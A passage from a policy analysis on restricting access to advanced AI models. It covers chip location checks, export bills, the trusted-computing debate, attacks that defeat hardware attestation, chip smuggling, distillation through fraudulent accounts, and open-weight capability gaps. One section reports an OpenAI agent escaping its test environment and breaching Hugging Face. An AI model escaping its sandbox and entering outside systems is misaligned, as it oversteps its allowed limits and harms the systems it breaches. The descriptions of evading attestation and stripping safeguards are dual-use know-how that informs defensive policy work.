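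Nvidia's conduct has since supported Foster on the first point. In December 2025 the company presented optional software that reports on the condition and use of customers' GPUs. Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its replies. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips. Since 30 November 2026 Nvidia has required specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it.

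The old claim was partly right, however. Software can locate a customer's chips if the customer agrees to install it. A cloud company that wants more chips from Nvidia has a strong reason to agree, but a smuggler will leave the software off. Nvidia can use missing reports to identify which chips to ask about, but only if the buyers were required to report.

These tools show where a chip is, but they do not restrict which models run on it or who uses it. A chip verified to be in Kuala Lumpur can still run any model its operator loads, for any customer, including a Shanghai company that was not allowed to import the chip. Location checks and customer checks therefore cover different gaps, and a government that wanted to control the use of particular models would need another measure, such as attestation of the weights.

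### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on a chip's location, though the requirement is looser than its supporters sometimes suggest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

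Timing a chip's replies is only one way to comply. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the bill lists "periodic on-site audits" as an example. Commerce would choose the mechanism, so it could satisfy the law by sending inspectors to count chips, without requiring any signal from the chips. The duty also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible on the date of enactment, so companies that still consider remote tracking infeasible could argue for audits.

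Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill does not require the audits to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could borrow chips for the count or move incriminating equipment out. The objection is sound, but Commerce could address it in the detailed rules. Rehman also complains that the deadlines are longer than in the May 2025 version, and suspects that industry pressure is the reason.

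In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add this bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Chinese government objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

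The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the bill contains the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. Techkoll does not list the Remote Access Security Act among the measures. If that act is not in the defence bill and the Senate does not pass it separately, it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The remote access rule will then remain the main American control on renting chips to Chinese companies.

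The defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the full House could vote on it the same week. If the bill becomes law before the end of the year with the March deadline unchanged, Commerce will have until December 2027 to choose a security mechanism for exported chips.

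## The case against conditions on running models

In the early 2000s, security researchers and free-software campaigners fought a plan to build attestation into home computers, because they thought owners should control their computers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to conditions on running models for a different reason. They think harm depends on what people do with a model's output, so defences should be placed at the targets of attacks. In July 2026, much of the technology industry signed a letter warning that restrictions would leave a few companies in control of advanced AI.

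### The dispute over trusted computing

Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD backed trusted computing, a plan for home computers. A chip in each PC would store a hash of the machine's hardware and software at start-up and release the keys to protected files only if the machine was in an approved state. The security researcher Ross Anderson (2003) objected in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* that this would "transfer the ultimate control of your PC from you" to whoever wrote the software.

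In Anderson's simplest example, Disney's server would send a film only after verifying that the PC was running an approved media player. That player could limit how often the customer watched the film, or charge a dollar each time. Anderson expected courts and governments to use the same mechanism, for example to order every compliant PC to delete a banned document.

Anderson thought the main economic effect would be on competition. A law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office in 2003 only had to install another program, train its staff and convert its files. If it held protected documents from a thousand clients, it would need a signed certificate from each of them before switching. Owners could turn the chip off, but they would lose the keys to their protected files. He warned that by 2008 the consequences of turning it off might be intolerable.

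Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, preferred to call trusted computing "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*. He feared that every operation might come to need explicit permission, and that a computer would lose some of its functions if it did not fetch new rules from the internet. FlexHEG devices that stop working after a few months without an update would work similarly, although their designers want to keep enforcement off personal devices.

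Stallman objected to trusted computing, not to encryption itself. Someone who decrypts an ordinary encrypted message has a file they can copy or forward. Under trusted computing, they might be able to read the message on screen but would never get the file. Similarly, if a model's weights can be decrypted only in protected memory, its users can ask it questions but can't inspect it, alter it or move it to another machine.

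In 2015 Stallman added a note to his essay saying that the chips in PCs had failed as a means of remote attestation and were not dangerous. By 2022 a newer version of the chip supported remote attestation, and he called the threat "terrifyingly real". Phones were affected too. Google's check for official versions of Android already stopped some banking apps from running on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android.

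### Owner override

Seth Schoen was more sympathetic to the hardware in *Trusted Computing* (2003), a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. He welcomed protected memory and safer storage for keys, but he objected that attestation treats a change the owner makes on purpose the same way as a change made by a virus.

Schoen thought computer owners sometimes need to be able to lie about the software they run. Some online banks at the time required Microsoft's browser, and customers with other browsers set them to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Attestation would have let the banks detect this and lock those customers out. Schoen argued that the usual defence of attestation, that it is voluntary, means little when people who refuse it lose access to services they need.

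His remedy, owner override, would let a person who was physically at the computer and had the owner's credentials make the chip sign a report describing any software they chose. A virus could not do this, so an ordinary report would still reveal changes the owner didn't know about. An employer that owned its staff's computers would hold the override, so it could still check what the computers were running.

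Override would defeat key release in the earlier example of the customer who removed the usage log. That customer's machine would otherwise report the register value 1fd2, and the model's owner would refuse to send the key. With override, the customer tells the chip to report the approved value, b74e, together with the verifier's fresh nonce. The signature is valid, so the owner sends the key, and the altered program runs the model without a log. A model's owner who knew that customers could do this would have no reason to trust the report.

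Whether override helps or harms a user depends on who owns the machine.

| Who checks what | Who holds the override | Does the check still work? |
|---|---|---|
| A user checks their own laptop for tampering | The user | Yes |
| An employer checks a company laptop | The employer | Yes |
| A model's owner checks a customer's machine before sending the key | The customer | No |
| An inspector checks which model a data centre is running | The data centre's owner | No |
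| A user checks an AI company's server before sending a prompt | The AI company | No |

The last case is a serious drawback. Services such as Cohere's let users verify a server before trusting it with private text, and override would let the company report approved software while running something else. Schoen accepted a loss of this kind, acknowledging that override would stop people from relying on a distant computer whose owner they distrusted and would rule out using attestation to stop cheating in online games, as Call of Duty now does. But in 2003 few people were sending medical questions to somebody else's server. Putting override in personal devices but not in data centres would keep most of what Schoen wanted while still letting users check on the company.

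### Google's plan for browsers

*Intent to Prototype* (Wiser, 2023) announced in May 2023 that Google would try out attestation in its Chrome browser. Under the plan, called Web Environment Integrity, a website could ask for a signed description of the visitor's device and software. Google's engineers hoped this would help sites tell people from bots and catch fake login pages.

EFF's *WEI?* granted that these claims were arguably partly true, but compared the plan to handcuffing every shopper to prevent theft. Users could refuse to send a report but could no longer send a false one, and a site could turn away anyone who refused.

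The engineers had foreseen this and were considering a safeguard. Chrome would send no report from a small percentage of the computers that could have sent one. At 5%, a site that insisted on reports would lose 5% of its otherwise acceptable Chrome visitors, who would complain. EFF doubted that this would be enough, because some sites would accept the loss and because Google, which earns more from advertising when it can verify more clicks, would choose the percentage. The safeguard would be no use for protecting a model's weights, since one wrongly admitted machine might be enough to leak them.

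Google dropped the plan in November 2023. In 2026 it began an experiment called reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, which EFF considers just as bad because it lets sites and apps block phones with modified versions of Android. According to the GrapheneOS forum's *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops*, people on Windows or Linux sometimes have to scan a code with a certified phone before a website will let them in. The post adds that Google's rules exclude GrapheneOS even though it is far more secure than the systems they allow. If that is right, the check tests whether Google has approved a system rather than whether the system is secure.

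EFF does not want to ban attestation. It suggests that voting machine makers could use it to check their equipment, and that human rights workers could use it to find out whether a government had tampered with their phones.

### How far an owner's rights go

Supporters can reply that owning a machine has never given anyone the right to do whatever they like with it. Anderson himself reported that Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research in Europe, gave the example that people should not be able to wind back a car's odometer before selling it. The disputes of 2003 and 2023 were mostly about copied films, rival software and advertising, where the party asking for control was protecting its own revenue. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the people who suffer are patients who never agreed to the owner's choice of software. EFF's shoplifting comparison is much weaker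 in that case, because the loss does not fall only on the shop.

This reply justifies conditions only for models that could do such harm, not for a program that summarises email.

The ownership argument is strongest against licences built into people's own chips and attestation demanded of their own laptops. It does not work against identity checks by a company that hosts a model. Someone who uses ChatGPT is using OpenAI's computers, and if owners decide what their machines do, OpenAI is entitled to ask for a passport. Opponents of these checks need a different argument, such as privacy or market power.

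### Defences where attacks land

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model may not have the information needed to identify misuse. Suppose a fraudster requests an email telling an employee that a project deadline has moved and asking them to open the attached schedule. Thousands of honest managers send the same message every day. The fraudster never shows the model the attachment, which is the harmful part, so the model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails at all.

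Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biology. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They do want models to refuse requests for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children.

Critics of these conditions want most defences placed where attackers use the output. An email scanner can examine the attachment, and a blocklist can stop an employee from opening a fraudulent site. Both work equally well whether the message came from a person, an open-weight model or a closed one. A chip that proved it was running an approved filter would add little, because the filter would check only the message's text, which is harmless by itself.

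The debate over Anthropic's Mythos models produced a new version of the argument, about where governments direct their effort. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* observes that the new models have sped up finding software flaws but not repairing them, and criticises the US government for concentrating on restricting models when operators of critical infrastructure need help. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also warns that keeping models from bad actors could divert money and political attention from better defences. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, as accepting that nobody can now restrict these capabilities to benign users. That claim depends a good deal on how far open-weight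 models lag behind closed ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less opposed to access controls than their title suggests. They call the ability to monitor requests a notable potential advantage of closed models. An investigator who can read hundreds of requests from one account, perhaps after an attack, has far more information than a filter that checks a single request, and the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. They suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Their central point, that a request doesn't reveal its purpose, is a good argument against relying on filters. It is a much weaker argument against identity checks, and is also OpenAI's main reason for checking who its cybersecurity users are.

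They rated the extra risk from open models in automated searches for software flaws as low. That judgement is now out of date, because Anthropic's partners have since found thousands of serious flaws with Mythos Preview. The phishing example still holds because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more specific reason in a statement the company published in July 2026. He worries that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. A company can update an email scanner quickly, but defending against such a virus would take years even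 in the best case, as the American programme to develop Covid vaccines showed.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that downstream defences also place a great burden on the rest of society. For example, everyone now has to doubt realistic videos. They think AI developers ought morally to bear some of this burden but see no legal tool to make them do so.

### Who can afford to comply

Anderson argued in 2003 that certification could hurt small developers without banning anything. Under trusted computing, anyone could still modify open-source software, but the modified copy would lack the certificate it needed to work with protected programs. Getting a new certificate would mean paying a laboratory, and he thought the price would be high enough to exclude volunteers.

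A rule that chips may run only approved models would have the same effect, because a model with altered weights would need new approval. Suppose each approval cost $50,000. A company with 10 million customers would pay half a cent per customer, while a hospital that had adapted a model for 500 staff would pay $100 per staff member.

By July 2026 the worry about concentration had become a public dispute. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that the two companies were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said that scrutiny of these models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Two days later, Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments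 had both signalled plans to restrict the models.

On the same day, a group of companies published an open letter defending open-weight models. The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, and by 3 August there were more than 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without training one, and spare customers from depending on a single supplier. They acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they warn that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". In June, customers had suddenly lost access to two closed Anthropic models.

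The letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions" on open models. It doesn't mention attestation or identity checks, so it is weak evidence of what the signatories think about either. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI signed, although they mostly offer closed models, and OpenAI runs identity checks of its own. Anthropic did not sign. There are commercial interests on both sides, so they don't settle the matter. Rules against open weights would help companies that sell access to closed models, while Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies that signed can sell or rent out chips for running open ones.

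Gomes is concerned with concentration between countries. He cites a count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which only 30 offered GPUs. China and the United States had 49 of the cloud regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. A government without such hardware can download a smaller open-weight model and run it on ordinary servers. Without that option, it has to send its citizens' data to a foreign company, or people turn to unapproved tools. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that he cites, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. This suggests that employees often break workplace bans, but it doesn't show what would happen if open weights became unavailable.

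Gomes nevertheless supports attestation in chips, which puts him at odds with Stallman. He would have the hardware keep a signed record of large training runs and tie each running copy of the most capable models to an attested machine. A device that missed a compliance check would lose some capabilities but would not shut down at once. Gomes also wants independent audits, rules that expire unless renewed, and approval from several parties before any enforcement, though Stallman would presumably object to the check however many parties approved it.

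### The Hugging Face breach

The opponents' favourite example is a break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent, during a test, used two of the company's models, one of them an unreleased prototype, to escape its closed test environment and get into outside systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took responsibility five days later and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test.

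Hugging Face's defenders used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to contain the breach. On 27 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promises to build and share open security tools. They cited the incident as evidence that defenders need such tools. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues more generally that open models give defenders the same class of capabilities that attackers can get.

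The breach does show that an open-weight model was good enough to help in a real emergency. It also exposes a gap in permission schemes. No check on users would have prevented the breach, because OpenAI was running its own models on its own authority, and any trusted access programme would have approved it. Delay is another problem. Even Anthropic's two-day target for approving basic defensive access is a long time for a company with an intruder in its systems, unless it applied beforehand.

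But one incident can't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers, who can also download GLM 5.2, or that a closed model would have done the job worse. Supporters of controls can also cite the incident, because the damage came from capable models running without safeguards, and anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment that did this to Llama-2 by retraining it. Closed models are vulnerable too if their developers let customers retrain them. In the same experiment, retraining OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, compromised its safeguards.

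### Testing open and closed models alike

Anthropic replied to the letter that it had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei agreed that open models can widen access and competition but rejected the claim that they necessarily make AI safer. He called for tighter controls on chips going to authoritarian governments, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He wants to use tests to determine whether a model favours attackers or defenders, whereas the letter's signatories tend to assume the answer.

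Responding to the charge of regulatory capture, Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with revenue or training costs below a set level, or apply only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computation, but he thought this was very different from a future with only one or a few companies.

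Such exemptions address much of Anderson's worry about the price of a certificate. A test before release also burdens users less than most of the schemes described earlier. If an open-weight model passed, anyone could run it on any machine without asking permission, and users would keep the control over their own computers that Stallman wants them to have.

The same test could still be harder for an open model to pass. A company that hosts a closed model can point to its filters, its monitoring and its power to close accounts. A developer who publishes weights can't count on any of these, so a fair tester would have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Two equally capable models could then get different results. Supporters would say this reflects a real difference in risk, while opponents would call it a disguised ban on the most capable open models. The opponents would be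 largely right about models above the danger line.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lau and colleagues. OpenAI can do that to a model on its own servers, but a developer whose weights are on thousands of other people's machines could comply only if those machines were built to accept the developer's commands.

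## How well the checks hold up in practice

People have tried hard to get past attestation, export controls and account checks, and many have succeeded. Chip licences haven't been tested in this way, because nobody has built chips that require them.

### What chip makers leave out of their guarantees

Chip makers designed trusted execution environments mainly to protect a customer's data from software that the cloud company controls. These companies promise much less protection against someone who can open the server. Intel (2025) says its standard memory encryption gives limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access and does not stop that attacker from altering or replaying data. AMD excludes physical attacks from the scope of its SEV-SNP technology, and Nvidia's documents exclude them too.

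In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that defeated the latest protections in Intel and AMD processors. It also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on those processors' protected virtual machines. SecurityWeek put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) says the attack takes three minutes for someone who also controls the operating system, as a server's owner normally does.

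AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because such attacks are out of scope. Intel also left its position unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025). SecurityWeek reported that the researchers behind a similar attack earlier that year confirmed that no software or firmware update could repair the flaw. AMD does sometimes go beyond its stated scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that also requires physical access.

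Some attacks don't require opening the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes an attack that could let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestation reports. This failure is more serious by AMD's own standards, because its design treats the host's firmware as untrusted. Intel's *TDXRay* (April 2026) responded to a paper showing that a host could infer private data from protected virtual machines. Intel said careful programming inside the virtual machine can prevent this.

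Outsiders know less about Nvidia's part of the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so a lack of published attacks on it would be weak evidence that it is secure.

### Why possession matters

A threat model for cloud computing can reasonably leave out physical attacks. A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine from Google relies on Google to guard the building. An employee who wanted to tamper with the server would have to get past locks, cameras and colleagues, and Google would lose customers if the tampering became public.

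Under a licence scheme, the person the scheme is meant to restrain has the chip. The same is true when a model's owner sends an encrypted model to a customer's own server. The customer can spend months on an attack, practise on spare machines, and work unobserved. Anyone who already has the server can afford the attack equipment, which costs very little by comparison, but they still need the skill to carry out the attack.

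Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to find out how well the machines are physically protected. A data centre company can help by showing which certificates belong to its machines. A model's owner could then release keys only to machines in buildings run by companies they trust. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes permission depend on a company's physical security as well as on the chip, and it rules out laptops and most customers' own servers.

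The harm from a failure depends on what the attestation was protecting. If a dishonest host reads one hospital's data, the damage is serious but limited to that hospital. If a model's owner releases the decryption key because of a forged report, the attacker can copy the weights, and the owner can't recall the copies.

FlexHEG and Petrie's security blocks are meant to withstand a hostile owner, but nobody can test their defences until they are built.

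### Smuggled chips

The largest smuggling case concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two other people with conspiring to send AI servers to China illegally. Supermicro is not a defendant. The charges are unproven (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026).

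According to Converge Digest's account of the indictment, the server purchases in 2024 and 2025 totaled about $2.5 billion, and prosecutors say that about $510 million worth of American-assembled systems went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Less careful news reports gave the $2.5 billion total as the value of the smuggled goods. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis wrote for Reuters that the defendants had allegedly helped smuggle "at least" that much, and Gerut (2026) used the same figure in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*.

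If a server with eight chips cost $300,000, even the smaller sum, $510 million, would pay for 1,700 servers, or 13,600 chips. That is about 18 times the number of H100s that triggers the new remote access rule. But one case can't show how many chips reach China in total.

The Justice Department alleges that the defendants used false records, staged inspections and thousands of "dummy" servers to mislead Supermicro's compliance staff and US officials. The Chip Security Act would let the government rely on periodic audits, but an inspector who only counts boxes or cabinets could mistake dummies for real servers. A dummy would fail a check that required each chip to sign a fresh challenge, because it has no chip to sign with.

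A real chip can't answer a location check while it is switched off, and chips may often be off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers often stay in their boxes at data centres for weeks or months before being set up. A location rule would need either a deadline for switching the chips on or inspectors to open the boxes.

Huang also told the committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a long supply chain in which the smuggler might be a customer of a customer's customer. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) describes his account of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that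 bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia tried to inspect the shipments, but Megaspeed blocked some of the checks, and Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but the Justice Department is investigating.

By the time a seller refuses further orders, the buyer already has the earlier chips. Some buyers don't need to smuggle chips at all, because they can use them remotely. In the committee's opening statement, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

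### False accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but Chinese AI companies have used them anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges for training their own models. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of ordinary customers. Some traffic also came through other companies' cloud platforms, and new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

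The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
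| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges. Some of the increase since February may reflect better detection.

The figures come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But it has described its evidence in some detail, including account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek employees to a House committee.

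Most of this evidence concerns weak checks. The February campaigns took place before Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April. The resellers opened accounts with false names, disposable email addresses and fake or stolen cards, or used stolen API keys (the codes that let a program use an account). Anthropic can now demand identity documents from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail this check.

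Document checks would raise the price of using many accounts, but perhaps not by enough to deter a large company. If Alibaba had needed a different person to pass a check for each of its 3,500 accounts and had paid each of them $50, it would have spent $175,000, which a company of its size could easily afford. But finding thousands of people would have made the operation harder to hide, and Alibaba would have had to pay again after every mass ban. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

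Anthropic's strictest check has a better record. In September the company said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. But the copiers may have found the public models good enough, and Anthropic can report only the attempts it notices.

### Users who never meet the check

Someone who buys access from a reseller sends requests through the reseller's account and may never have to show identification. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

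*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resale of model access in academic research. Among papers from two major 2024 conferences, the researchers found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of them through an unofficial reseller. By searching other published code for the same addresses, they identified 17 resellers and 187 papers that relied on them. Individuals whose identity the researchers could not verify ran 15 of the 17 services. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some official services are unavailable.

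Buyers may not get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 of the resellers' models, and 11 failed a test designed to recognise a model from its answers. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the three resellers tested. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the paper was written. This unreliability may deter casual users more than the identity check does.

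Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a person and asked whether their behaviour was abnormal. Anthropic could not have identified this user through any check on Moonshot's accounts.

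A stolen API key causes a similar problem, because the requests appear to come from its rightful owner. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even if the company had passed every identity check, that would not have stopped the thieves.

### Which adversaries each check slows

How well a check works depends heavily on who is trying to get past it. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. They do not account for open-weight models, which give all four adversaries another way to avoid the checks.

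| Adversary | Identity checks | Attestation on servers | Controls on chip sales and rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Strong, unless they find a reseller | Strong | Hardly any effect |
| Criminal group | Moderate | Strong on rented machines, weaker on its own | Weak |
| Company | Weak for a few accounts, moderate for thousands | Weak on its own machines | Moderate |
| State | Weak | Weak on machines it holds | Moderate for large purchases |

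Casual users usually lack the skill to attack a server and have little reason to pay a stranger for access. Criminals have more reason to try, but a document check forces them to steal an account, pay a helper or risk putting their own name on record. Chip controls barely affect them because a fraud operation needs few chips.

For companies, scale matters most, because large operations are harder to hide. A company can afford false accounts, but thousands of them create patterns Anthropic can detect, and buying thousands of chips involves suppliers and shippers who may be caught. The alleged Supermicro scheme needed false paperwork and a stock of dummy servers. A model's safeguards can also push a company to use other models. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff thought those models had weaker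 safeguards.

States can combine all these ways of evading the checks, and they have less to fear from prosecution. Anthropic found that a group whose methods match Russian state espionage had used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, although Anthropic does not support access from Russia. Attestation is a poor defence against a government that holds the server and employs skilled engineers. Chip controls can still slow a state that wants many advanced chips, since it can't easily make them itself.

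Weaker adversaries can also benefit when a stronger one succeeds. If a state or company extracts a model's weights and publishes them, a casual user can download them.

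## Whether freely downloadable models defeat the checks

A check on one model restrains only people who can't get a comparable model without passing the check. If Anthropic or OpenAI turns someone away, that person can download an open-weight model instead, so the refusal matters only to the extent that the open model is worse. Researchers usually measure the difference as the number of months between the best closed models reaching the open model's level and the open model's release.

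### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. By this measure, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

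The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds longer lags. It estimates each model's ability from the tasks the model solves, adjusting for task difficulty, and compares it with that of earlier models. The Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025.

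The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On a private CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

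| Measured by | Field | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
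| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a range for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks because it ran two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

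Open models are still weakest at long attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, completed the same 32 steps in one attempt out of ten. The two best closed models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so a real one would be harder to attack.

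These comparisons also overstate how useful the closed models are to the public, because CAISI tested their capabilities with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, which a member of the public can't do. When it left the safeguards on and set ten exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused. A hacker without trusted access may therefore be better off with an unrestricted open model, even one several months behind, than with a closed model that might decline to help.

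CAISI gives no estimate of the lag for biology. Its biology test recorded whether a model would answer sensitive questions, and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models. This shows that its safeguards are weaker, but gives little indication of how useful the model would be to someone making a weapon.

### What it takes to run one

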